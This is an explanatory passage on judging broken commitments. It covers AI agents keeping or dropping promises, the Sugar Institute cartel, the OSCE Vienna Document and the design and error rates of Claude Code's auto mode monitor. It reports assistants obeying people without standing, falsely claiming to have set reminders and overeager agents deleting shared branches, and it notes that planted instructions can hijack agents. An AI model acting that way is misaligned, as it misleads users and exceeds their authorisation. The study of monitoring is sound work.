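All five would have earned 2.00 if everyone had ordered the expensive dish. When Llama announced first, the payoffs are consistent with the other agents always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude. Whenever Llama ordered the cheap dish, it helped pay for the others' expensive ones.

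Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating the others' announcements as binding, so that it ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would. This can't be the whole explanation, because in all-Llama groups the agents ordered the cheap dish even after everyone had announced the expensive one. Llama may simply have been more willing to cooperate. The pattern also didn't hold in every group. In the group with two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents were 2.85 points ahead in the published figures, and the researchers don't explain why.

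Whichever explanation is right, the owners of A and B should test that particular pair before relying on its announcements if the two agents run on different models. Testing either model with copies of itself would not have revealed Llama's losses.

### Whose cancellation counts

In the games, no player can excuse another from an announcement, so they don't test the effect of permission. Wei and colleagues study permission in a simulated office, where an assistant in a shared chat channel has promised Alice to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering equipment when a quote arrives. Someone then cancels the request, either with the standing to do so (Alice or a delegate she has named) or without it (another colleague, her manager or a bot). The researchers wrote 1,440 such episodes, used a quarter of them to tune the experiment, and reported results for the other 1,080.

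The assistant can make two opposite errors. In an unauthorised release, it drops the promise on the word of someone without standing. In an override, it keeps the promise after someone with standing has cancelled it. A test has to measure both, because an assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error completely, and one that always did would avoid the second. The table shows the results when the assistant had no policy on who may cancel:

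| Model | Dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled | Kept a promise after Alice directly cancelled it | Dropped a promise, without asking Alice, after a message from someone without standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

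The first column shows how often a model failed to act for other reasons, such as forgetting. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone had, so it was mostly forgetting rather than obeying the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from one badly written task, in which the model had to post an announcement but wasn't given the text.

The last column mixes direct instructions with hints and messages from bots. When one of Alice's colleagues gave a direct instruction, Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise 89% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83%. When Alice's manager gave the instruction, they dropped it 97% and 100% of the time, respectively.

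Overrides are hard for an adherence monitor to detect because the agent does what it said it would do. Qwen3.5 9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then lost track of it and carried out the task a few messages later when the condition came true. An unauthorised release, in which a colleague tells the assistant to stop, looks to Alice like a broken promise, though the assistant was only obeying the colleague and gained nothing by it. She needs to know who told the assistant to stop before she can decide what to fix.

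Alice may not learn of such changes, because the models seldom reported them without a policy. When a delegate Alice had named cancelled a task, the models told her in at most 19% of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The cancellation was legitimate, but Alice would have seen only that the work had not been done. The models also relied too readily on hearsay. When a colleague reported that Alice had cancelled a task, four of the six models checked with her in at most 10% of cases.

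Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph of policy. Under this policy, only the requester or someone they name may cancel, managers have no such power by default, and the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester and tell them when a delegate cancels. This helped the two models that had been too obedient. The share of episodes handled correctly rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol now told Alice about a delegate's cancellation 88% of the time. But the policy did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled tasks, and the rate at which GPT-6 Luna overrode cancellations by Alice or her delegate rose from 21% to 49%.

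In some episodes, Alice cancelled the promise, and a colleague without standing then told the assistant to go ahead anyway. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of cases, often without waiting for the original condition to be met. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, obeyed in 8%. A monitor should therefore check the latest message from someone with standing, which may not be the latest message in the channel.

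### A ledger of promises

To find out what information the models were missing, Wei and colleagues gave them different pieces of it. A reminder of who was owed each promise reduced unauthorised releases in most models, but Gemma's overrides rose from 53% to 74%. The reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it, and Gemma acted on this outdated entry. When the researchers added a line recording the cancellation, Gemma's overrides fell to 32%.

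A deployed agent has no experimenter to keep such records, so the researchers gave five of the models a ledger to maintain themselves. The agent records each promise in the ledger, along with whom it is owed to, whether it is still open, and who changed its status. The ledger alone nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 4%, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 21% to zero.

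Without a policy, however, the agents often recorded cancellations by people with no right to cancel. They did so in 42% to 85% of the relevant episodes, depending on the model, and then acted on these entries. The best results came from using the ledger and the policy together:

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
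| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

The figures are the share of episodes handled correctly, which included telling Alice when the situation required it. Only GPT-6 Luna's improvement over the policy alone is clearly larger than chance could explain.

Letting a model reason before it answered had a similar effect to the ledger. Without a policy, reasoning reduced Gemma's overrides from 53% to 9% but raised its unauthorised releases, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, from 11% to 46%. Gemma remembered better who had said what, and this included statements from people it should have ignored.

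A ledger would make deviations much easier for a monitor to investigate. If an entry reads "released by Bob", the monitor can check whether Bob had the authority to cancel and ask him whether he did. But the agent writes the entry itself, and a dishonest agent could invent a release, so the ledger is not verifiable evidence. None of the assistants in this experiment had a reason to invent one. The conversations were also scripted, and only Alice ever replied to questions. A real office would offer more ways to check, but also more sources of confusion.

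### Promises that could never be kept

All the promises in that office were feasible. Tang and colleagues instead examine empty commitments, which an agent has no means of carrying out. They gave models 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and varied the tools available. In the simplest set-up, the model had no tools and no information about when it would run again.

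In that set-up, the four small open models failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses and never made a false claim. It usually explained that it could not help in this way. However, it also judged all the responses, including its own.

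The choice of requests raised the open models' failure rate. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests themselves, because records of real conversations contained few suitable ones. Requests drawn from existing collections of customer-support messages and voice-assistant commands led to failures about a quarter of the time.

Even with a scheduler available, the open models failed in 14.8% of responses. In some of these failures, the model promised to send a reminder but didn't schedule one. Tang and colleagues call such a promise unanchored. The user can't tell it from a promise backed by a scheduled reminder, because the message is the same.

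The experiments tested three remedies. The first told the model what it could and could not do after the conversation ended. The second also instructed it to use the right tool or admit it couldn't help. The third checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
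|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Add instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Rewriting looks best, but its score is probably inflated because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting also leaves the missing reminder unset and only makes the agent admit it.

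The checker needs only the agent's reply, the tools the agent called and a description of what the agent can do, so the check can run before anyone relies on the promise. This is much as A could check B's battery level before arranging its deliveries.

The checker caught 92% of the failures identified by human labelers, but only 69% of its flags were correct, mostly because it classified honest refusals and requests for more information as promises. The sample was chosen to include many suspicious responses, so a smaller share of flags would be correct for a model that seldom fails, just as most flags on B's overstays were wrong when defection was rare. Since a flag at this stage leads only to a question or a rewritten message, A can tolerate far more false alarms than if each one led to a ban.

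## Historical records of a sugar cartel and a military notification rule

People in laboratory games lose a few pounds at most by misjudging a partner, and a language model loses nothing. Companies and governments have made the same judgement with far more at stake. In the late 1920s, American sugar refiners met almost every week to hear each other's accusations and excuses. In 2021 and 2022, several European governments used a procedure that gives a state 48 hours to explain its unusual troop movements.

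### The refiners' agreement

The refiners founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute, in December 1927. Demand for sugar had fallen and the refineries had far more capacity than they needed, so each of the fifteen or so firms was tempted to win customers with secret discounts. The firms wanted to control production, but their lawyer told them they could not. They adopted a Code of Ethics instead, which required every refiner to announce its prices and terms and give no secret concessions. Other rules standardised contracts, storage and shipping charges, so that firms had fewer ways to disguise a discount.

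In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) reconstructed how the firms policed this agreement, mainly from the private notes of Louis Placé, vice president of the refiner McCahan. The notes cover nearly a hundred meetings between January 1929 and July 1930.

The refiners spent part of these meetings working out what their own rules meant. For example, they decided that a thirty-day contract ended thirty days after it began, not on the same date of the next month. They also kept closing loopholes. At first the rules only stopped refiners from storing sugar in a customer's own warehouse, since storage could hide a discount. When some refiners moved their sugar to warehouses affiliated with brokers, the Institute extended the ban. It issued such decisions as formal interpretations of the code, and members cited earlier ones as precedents. If A and B had once settled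 whether "leave at 10:00" meant that charging would stop or that the bay would be empty, they would not have had to argue about it again.

### Notice before leaving a rule

Genesove and Mullin describe an agreement with two levels: a set of detailed rules, and a higher-level understanding that firms would follow those rules but could break one if they told the other members first. When Revere, a Boston refiner, considered cutting its rail charges to the cheaper rate for shipping by water, it informed the Institute before acting. The US Justice Department later stated that firms had to give at least fifteen days' notice before going against a decision by the Institute's board, but Genesove and Mullin could not confirm this.

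A refiner that cut its shipping charges without warning could win customers before its rivals reacted. Advance notice removed this advantage, because rivals could cut their own charges on the same day and customers would have no reason to switch. A refiner that gave notice therefore gained only if the change still benefited it after its rivals had copied it.

This would work less well at the charging bay, because a fuller battery is worth the same to B's owner whether or not A was warned. Notice would help A find another bay, but B would still gain by overstaying.

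Notice also prevented misunderstandings. In the autumn of 1929, a refiner called Savannah had to change how it did business to meet competition. It waited for a board meeting, explained the conditions it faced and discussed with the other refiners why it had to act. Its public announcements then caused no upheaval. The following March, the representative of another refiner, Godchaux, praised Savannah for this and complained about firms that had since announced drastic changes without warning. Their rivals had responded with their own announcements, which pushed the industry into "deplorable and expensive practices".

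Godchaux had learned this after it withheld its statistics in November 1929 and stopped the Institute from auditing its stocks. It was protesting that a rival, Colonial, was storing sugar in warehouses affiliated with buyers. The other refiners held that Colonial's conduct gave Godchaux no right to break the rules in secret, and that Godchaux should respond openly, as Savannah had.

The Institute also sometimes gave formal permission. Savannah had considered resigning because Hershey, a Cuban refiner outside the Institute, was taking its business. To keep Savannah in, the members passed a resolution that allowed any of them to meet Hershey's competition if they told the Institute which competitor they were responding to and exactly where. Unlike with most escape clauses, members paid no fee to use it. The resolution covers all four questions suggested earlier for judging a deviation: it recognised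 a reason, came from the group with the standing to permit the change, required notice, and limited the deviation to the territory where the reason applied.

### Hearings

When a refiner suspected another of cheating, it usually brought the accusation to a meeting before doing anything else. Genesove and Mullin ask why the firms argued when they could have retaliated. One answer is that the accused might not have meant to break the agreement. The other is that a firm that retaliated alone could be mistaken for a cheat itself, as happened to Godchaux.

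In March 1929, American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of secretly cutting its prices by loading sugar onto customers' barges without charge. Both firms sold sugar "free on board" (F.O.B.). American argued that this only required the seller to put the sugar within reach of the vessel's lifting tackle, and that the vessel paid for loading. Several people testified that the trade had always understood the term this way. Federal replied that "free on board" should be taken literally, and that American was describing a different term, "free alongside". Federal may well have believed that its competitors loaded barges free too. Even a full account of what happened at the barges would not have shown investigators whether Federal had cheated, because the dispute was over what the firms had agreed.

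In other cases, the facts settled the matter. Refiners often failed to make customers take delivery within thirty days, and a refiner that let a contract run longer could be secretly favouring its customer. But the meetings traced late deliveries to a shortage of barges, problems with the vacuum pans used in refining, or other unforeseen events. These cases resemble the jammed latch. Some accusations were wrong. One of the Institute's investigators reported a concession on a large amount of powdered sugar, but the refiner had made an allowance on a single barrel that had caked.

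In the most instructive case, Godchaux was accused of selling sugar through Edgar, a large Detroit brokerage firm that also ran warehouses. The Institute barred refiners from selling through anyone who did both. An investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a sale from Godchaux to Edgar. Placé examined it after the meeting and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told all the refiners about the error. Placé still did not think Godchaux was innocent. He expected Edgar to end up selling the twenty railway cars of sugar in question, and thought Godchaux "too clever" to leave such obvious proof. The refiners dropped the invoice as evidence even though at least one of them still believed the charge.

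The hearings worked partly because firms could check much of what they heard. The Institute employed investigators, and customers and brokers passed on information. In a companion study, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin (1999) found no sign that members falsified the statistics they sent to the Institute, except in the weekly report of sugar that customers had ordered but not yet received. Rivals used that report to decide how strictly to enforce their own contracts. A monitor should perhaps expect the least honesty in the reports that other agents act on most directly.

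### How the refiners answered cheating

Some accusations were true. Spreckels overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. Another refiner, Arbuckle, knowingly sold sugar to a dummy company that fronted for Edgar. When the Institute uncovered a single incident of this kind, the firm confessed, tried to justify itself or, more often, blamed its broker. It then stopped the practice, and the matter usually ended there.

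If a firm kept cheating or broke a rule openly, the others typically did the same thing in return. When one refiner lowered its rail charges to the barge rate, its rivals did the same. They didn't change their prices or credit terms in response, although economic theory suggests that they could have deterred cheating better by retaliating in every way at once. Firms often threatened to match a practice before doing so, which gave the offender a chance to stop. For a time, the refiners agreed that every firm could take as long to deliver as the slowest one needed.

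This is very different from the automatic price wars in Green and Porter's model, which deter all cheating by punishing firms even when none has cheated. The sugar refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms. A firm that was caught only had to stop, so it kept whatever it had gained until then.

The refiners also cared about reasons, unlike the firms in the model. The president of C&H, a Californian refiner that had not yet joined, threatened to "break the price" if he found that his sales had been low because eastern refiners had not enforced the thirty-day limit. Members hardly ever inferred cheating from market shares at the Institute's meetings, presumably because they had better evidence. Placé recorded only four discussions even loosely of this kind.

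Genesove and Mullin trace part of this restraint to the brokers, who earned a commission on every sale. A broker gained from stealing a customer with a secret discount and bore little of the damage to the cartel, so brokers may have committed many of the breaches on their own. Refiners could also cheat and blame their brokers. If every such breach had started a price war, the firms would have had to tell their brokers repeatedly to drop the rules and then resume them, which would have been hard to manage. An operator whose agent delegates work to other agents could have similar trouble telling who was responsible for a deviation.

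The refiners reserved harsher punishment for widespread cheating, which happened only in the South. One Texan refiner accepted a 42-day contract, and the offence was serious enough that the refiner's owner offered to fire his three top executives. The refiner later broke the rules again by paying a customer's storage costs through a dummy company. By June 1929, an investigator reported that the code was "dead in the water" in Texas. C&H, by then a member, refused to discuss individual violations there and threatened to ask for the whole code to be suspended in the territory.

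The members were not impartial judges. When Arbuckle's representative volunteered that his firm had sold to Edgar's front company, one of National's representatives demanded a new chairman, because he would not belong to an organisation whose members "brazenly" admitted breaking its rules. He then exchanged a glance with his colleague and calmed down at once, which led Placé to conclude that National had also sold to the front company.

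### What the sugar case can show

Placé's notes are unusually good evidence, because he wrote them for about six colleagues and had little reason to make the cartel look respectable. But he held strong views on how the Institute should operate, and his own firm took part in the disputes he described. His notes also start more than a year after the Institute was founded. They record only the cheating that somebody discovered, so we can't calculate how many defections the hearings missed.

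This one case shows that firms with a lot of money at stake can investigate before they retaliate and still keep a cartel going. It can't show that the hearings kept the cartel going, since there is no similar cartel without hearings to compare it with. Other cartels may work differently, as the railway cartel of the 1880s seems to have done. Genesove and Mullin also consider another reading of the sugar evidence, in which a firm openly changed its terms and the others followed. The followers may have been adapting to a new leader rather than punishing anyone.

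The refiners' success harmed their customers, who had no say in the agreement. Between 1927 and 1928, the refiners' margin over variable costs rose from 0.14 to 0.40 cents per pound, an increase of nearly 5% of the price of refined sugar. The margin stayed near or above 0.40 cents through the 1930s. Buyers also lost cheaper ways of shipping, because the refiners wanted uniform charges that would make discounts easier to spot. The secret price cuts that refiners saw as defection saved customers money. The Justice Department sued in 1931, the courts ruled against the Institute in 1934 and 1936, and its members dissolved it. A monitor can thus be careful and fair towards the parties to an agreement while helping them harm people outside it.

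### A right to ask about troops

The refiners wanted their agreement to survive, so an accused firm usually had something to gain by explaining itself. Governments that move troops towards a border may prefer to say nothing. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, has a procedure for asking them to explain such movements.

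The procedure is part of the Vienna Document 2011, a set of political commitments that make military activity more predictable. Every year, states exchange information about their forces and a calendar of their larger exercises. They must give 42 days' notice of an activity that involves more than 9,000 troops or exceeds limits on tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery. They must also invite observers if the activity exceeds higher limits, such as 13,000 troops. For some "snap" exercises, held without advance warning, they only have to give notice when the exercise begins. Neighbouring states can rely on these calendars and notices as announced plans.

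Chapter III covers what happens when a state sees something that doesn't fit. According to the OSCE, this risk reduction mechanism dates from the first Vienna Document, in 1990. It has three steps, all in paragraph 16:

1. A state that is worried about unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity outside normal peacetime locations can ask for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply.
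2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can request a meeting, which other interested states may attend.
3. It can then ask the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which take most of the OSCE's decisions, to meet in a joint session, where states can recommend ways to calm the situation.

The procedure has no penalty for a state that refuses to take part, and it doesn't entitle anyone to inspect the troops in question, though a state can host a voluntary visit to reassure its neighbours. The Vienna Document has a separate chapter on inspections, but a state can decline those too, as happened when Latvia requested one in 2022.

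### Two refusals

Ukraine used all three steps in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border and in occupied Crimea, and again in February 2022.

| | Spring 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine asks for an explanation | 7 April | 11 February |
| Russia replies that it has no significant activity to report | 9 April | 13–14 February |
| Meeting with interested states | 10 April, Russia absent | 15 February, Russia absent |
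| Joint session | 14 April, Russia present | 18 February, Russia absent |
| What followed | Partial withdrawal | Full-scale invasion on 24 February |

Russia's replies in April 2021 and in 2022 were almost the same. In the first, which appears in the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*, Russia wrote that it was not engaged in any significant military activity that it had to report under the Vienna Document. The US State Department (2023) quotes the second. Suspilne reported a Ukrainian spokesman as saying that the 2022 reply came a few hours after the deadline, contained none of the information Ukraine had asked for, and made accusations against Ukraine.

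Thirty-nine states attended the meeting of 10 April 2021, according to the UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*, which also records that a Russian delegate was in the room for the joint session four days later. Russia must have spoken there, because the official journal of the OSCE (2021) lists a Russian statement. (A later account, Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, says that Russia reportedly missed the joint session, but it relies on a news story dated 10 April, which must concern the earlier meeting.) Two weeks later, however, the US Mission to the OSCE complained that Russia still claimed its actions needed no further explanation.

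Most of these documents come from Ukraine and its supporters, but Russia openly confirmed that it had refused. In February 2022, TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless* quoted the Russian delegation in Vienna, which called the activity "routine and scheduled military exercises" and saw no grounds for a meeting. Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting* quoted Foreign Ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova, who also objected to how Ukraine's request described Crimea's status.

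Russia's argument relied partly on the limits for advance notice, but those limits don't apply to paragraph 16, which lets a state ask about any unusual and militarily significant activity, whatever its size. The State Department also thought it very unlikely that the deployments were below the limits. On the eve of the invasion, Russia had 22 battalion groups near Belgorod, just across the border from Ukraine. Such a group normally has about 750 soldiers, but to stay below 9,000 troops in total, these would have had to average no more than about 410.

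Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia invoked the same procedure against Belarus, which had announced a joint exercise with Russia two days before it began. The exercise wasn't on Belarus's annual calendar. Belarus replied on time, on 11 February 2022, and said the exercise was a snap exercise and too small to need notice. It attended the meeting that followed but evaded the questions. On 24 February, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

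### What a refusal to explain proves

Refusing a proper request proves that the state has broken its commitment to consult, but the two Ukrainian requests suggest that a refusal reveals little about whether the state plans to attack. Russia gave nearly the same answer before it partly withdrew in 2021 as before it invaded in 2022.

The UK's statement of April 2021 noted that Russia had declared that it would not take part in any Chapter III meetings at all. If a state refuses every time, each refusal says nothing new about its current intentions. Even an occasional bluffer would be hard to tell from an attacker. Suppose that a government planning an attack always refuses to explain, and that one that only wants to frighten its neighbour refuses four times in five. If the chance of an attack was 20% before the refusal, it is only about 24% afterwards. (These numbers are invented.)

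Russia knew how many troops it had sent and why, so it had the evidence to explain the deployment. But explaining it could have harmed Russia's interests, either by revealing military secrets or by easing the pressure the troops were meant to put on Ukraine. The refusals were therefore evidence mainly against Russia's claim that the exercises were routine, since a government that was running a routine exercise and did not want to alarm anyone could have shown that it was routine.

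Ukraine's Foreign Ministry drew a conclusion of about this strength in 2021. According to Rubryka's *Confirmation of intentions to continue military pressure* (2021), the ministry took the refusal as confirmation that Russia meant to keep up its military pressure and threats of force, a weaker claim than predicting an invasion.

Events in 2014 gave Ukraine more reason to worry. It had made a similar request that year, and Russia had failed to provide details and refused to attend meetings then too, according to the US mission (Kyiv Post, 2022). Russia seized Crimea the same year. But Ukraine had also sent 36 messages of concern about unusual Russian activity between 2014 and June 2021, according to its OSCE delegation's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 980th FSC Plenary Meeting* (2021). After so many alarms, other governments couldn't tell from another Russian refusal alone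 which one would end in an invasion.

Russia's response to inspectors did change. In May 2021 it let a Swiss team inspect parts of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In January 2022 it accepted a Latvian inspection near the borders with Ukraine and Belarus, but cancelled it ten days later, citing COVID-19. Such an excuse can be true, and a cancelled inspection doesn't prove an attack is coming. Still, a refusal is more informative from a state that agreed last time than from one that always refuses.

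Cooperation could also mislead. On 14 February 2022, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other's representatives observe their exercises. An observer could have taken this as evidence of Belarus's good faith, but ten days later Belarus let Russian forces invade Ukraine from its territory.

### What the other states could still learn

Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew critical attention to the Russian build-up but could neither reverse it nor prevent the attack. The procedure failed as a way of getting an explanation from Russia, but it was more useful to the states that listened.

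The 48-hour deadline set the point at which Russia's silence counted as a failure to answer. Without it, Russia could have said that a reply was on its way, and other governments would have had to decide for themselves when silence became a refusal. With it, Ukraine could request a meeting on 13 February and a joint session on 16 February, and each refusal went on record. Similarly, if B had to explain an overstay at the charging bay within five minutes, A would not need to guess how long an honest robot takes to write a message.

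The procedure also led governments to make claims that others could check. Belarus described its exercise as a snap exercise, but the Russian and Belarusian presidents had agreed to it on 29 December, 43 days before it started, which left just enough time for the normal 42 days' notice. On 3 February, Belarus refused a Latvian inspection, citing a sudden rise in coronavirus infections, but five days later it invited Latvian observers to the exercise. Both contradictions gave other states reason to trust Belarus's explanations less, though neither proved that an invasion was coming.

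At the meetings, dozens of governments heard the same questions and saw which ones went unanswered. Some had satellites and intelligence services and probably learned little new about the troops, while others depended much more on their allies for information. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, has noted that even countries that could watch other armies themselves saw added value in the European system. A shared record makes it easier for governments to agree that an explanation is missing and to respond together. Similarly, a firm in the sugar cartel needed the others' support before it could retaliate without looking like a cheat.

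The two arrangements differed most in the consequences of a refusal. A refiner that stayed away from the weekly meeting had to deal with the same rivals the next week, and they could copy what it was doing. A state that had decided to go to war lost little by not attending a meeting in Vienna. The refiners could also close a loophole within weeks, whereas the OSCE needs consensus and has not reissued the Vienna Document since 2011, although it was supposed to do so at least every five years. Ukraine and NATO members had long complained that Russia divided large exercises into smaller ones to stay below the limits. By 2021, 34 states supported a proposal to lower the limits, but Russia would not agree to modernise the document unless NATO changed its behaviour.

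On the day of the invasion, Russia extended its pause in inspections until 21 March, again because of COVID-19, and in May it made the pause indefinite. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), Russia confirmed in March 2023 that it had also stopped supplying yearly information about its forces. Russia's neighbours therefore lost part of the baseline they had used to judge whether a troop movement was unusual.

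## Field data from monitors of deployed AI agents

Monitors of coding agents may have less time to respond than the sugar refiners, who could wait a week for a hearing, or a government under the Vienna Document, which has 48 hours to answer. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and some, such as deleting files that have no backup, can't be undone. The companies that make these agents have built software to monitor them and have published some figures on how well it works.

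### How auto mode decides

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a second language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

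Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For everything else, the checking model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before making the final decision.
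4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to the user.

The model has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a narrower question than whether the action would help the user. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found the matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

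Auto mode therefore mainly checks one of the four questions suggested earlier for judging a deviation, whether someone with standing agreed to it. It removes the agent's messages before the check, so the checking model can't compare an action with a plan stated in them. Claude can abandon its plan without being blocked as long as the user's request covers the new action. This probably avoids many false alarms, since agents working alone often depart from their plans for harmless reasons.

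Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would approve, or it may misjudge how much an action will affect. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice. Auto mode blocks the action in all four cases. Unlike A at the charging bay, a monitor that acts before any harm occurs can work out the reason later.

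An overeager agent oversteps for its user's benefit and gains nothing itself, so it isn't a defector in the sense used so far. Auto mode's error rates therefore measure how well a monitor recognises agents that exceed their authority, and are much weaker evidence of how well it recognises agents that cheat.

### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's explanations

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's messages or the results of earlier commands, such as the contents of a file the agent opened. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because an agent could use them to persuasively rationalise its actions, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved them. An agent that has overstepped can make the same claim as one that hasn't.

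The checker doesn't receive the results of commands, so instructions planted in them can reach the agent but not the checker. When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the command results, the checker did worse on real cases of overreach. Because that test added both at once, it doesn't show how much harm the explanations in the messages did by themselves. A version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

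The drawback is that a justified action can look the same as an unjustified one. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, and the agent looks the number up correctly. The checker can't tell whether the agent found the number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback. At the depot, a monitor built this way would never learn of the hospital order from B.

An honest agent can still have its reason considered by asking the user, whose reply the checker receives. The reason then counts because someone with authority has accepted it. This takes time, and it fails when nobody is there to answer. If an unattended agent reaches the limit on blocks, auto mode ends the session.

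A monitor can also collect facts from a source that the agent didn't write. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the checker received information such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Anthropic strengthened the checker mainly by giving it more of this context. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding sessions to test auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes further, with an approver that considers a command's consequences and a test set-up that undoes the command if the approver blocks it.

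In the terms used earlier, auto mode discards cheap talk and has begun to accept verifiable evidence. The August results suggest that a monitor can use such evidence to recover much of what it loses by ignoring explanations, though some reasons, such as a phone call from a hospital, leave no record that software can read.

### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on real and invented actions:

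| What the test measured | Quick answer only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real cases of overeager agents | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick answer would have stopped.

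The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one here, but it represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the checker may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the checker treated this as consent to a command that overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. The office assistants that Wei and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they dropped a promise because of a message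 that only resembled a release from it.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is unauthorised (nobody has published the real figure). Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are unauthorised, and auto mode blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 authorised ones. Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or 17%, are therefore correct, for the same reason that most flags on B's overstays were wrong. The miss rate is also 17%, but that is a coincidence. The share of correct blocks depends heavily on the assumed rate of unauthorised actions. It would be about 68% if one action in 100 were unauthorised, and only 2% if one in 10,000 were.

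False alarms also add up over a session. If each authorised action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session of 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^200). The software company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions included a block, whether correct or not. At a rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 actions. Gusto's sessions may be that short, its false alarms may be rarer, or they may cluster in a few difficult sessions.

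Auto mode can tolerate so many wrong blocks because the agent can usually just try again. By the threshold rule for punishing, a block that is 17% likely to be correct is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Losing a production database is far more than five times as bad as having to retry. But the same block would be a very weak reason to stop using the agent. The rule of three blocks in a row relies on better evidence that something is wrong, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that keeps trying similar things will tend to trigger the same misjudgement each time.

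### A test with ambiguous requests

Anthropic's false-alarm figure describes ordinary work by its own staff. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were vague on purpose. They wrote 128 prompts in which it was clear what the user wanted done but not how much the agent could affect in doing it, for tasks such as restarting a service or removing old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts:

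| | Blocked | Allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 19% |
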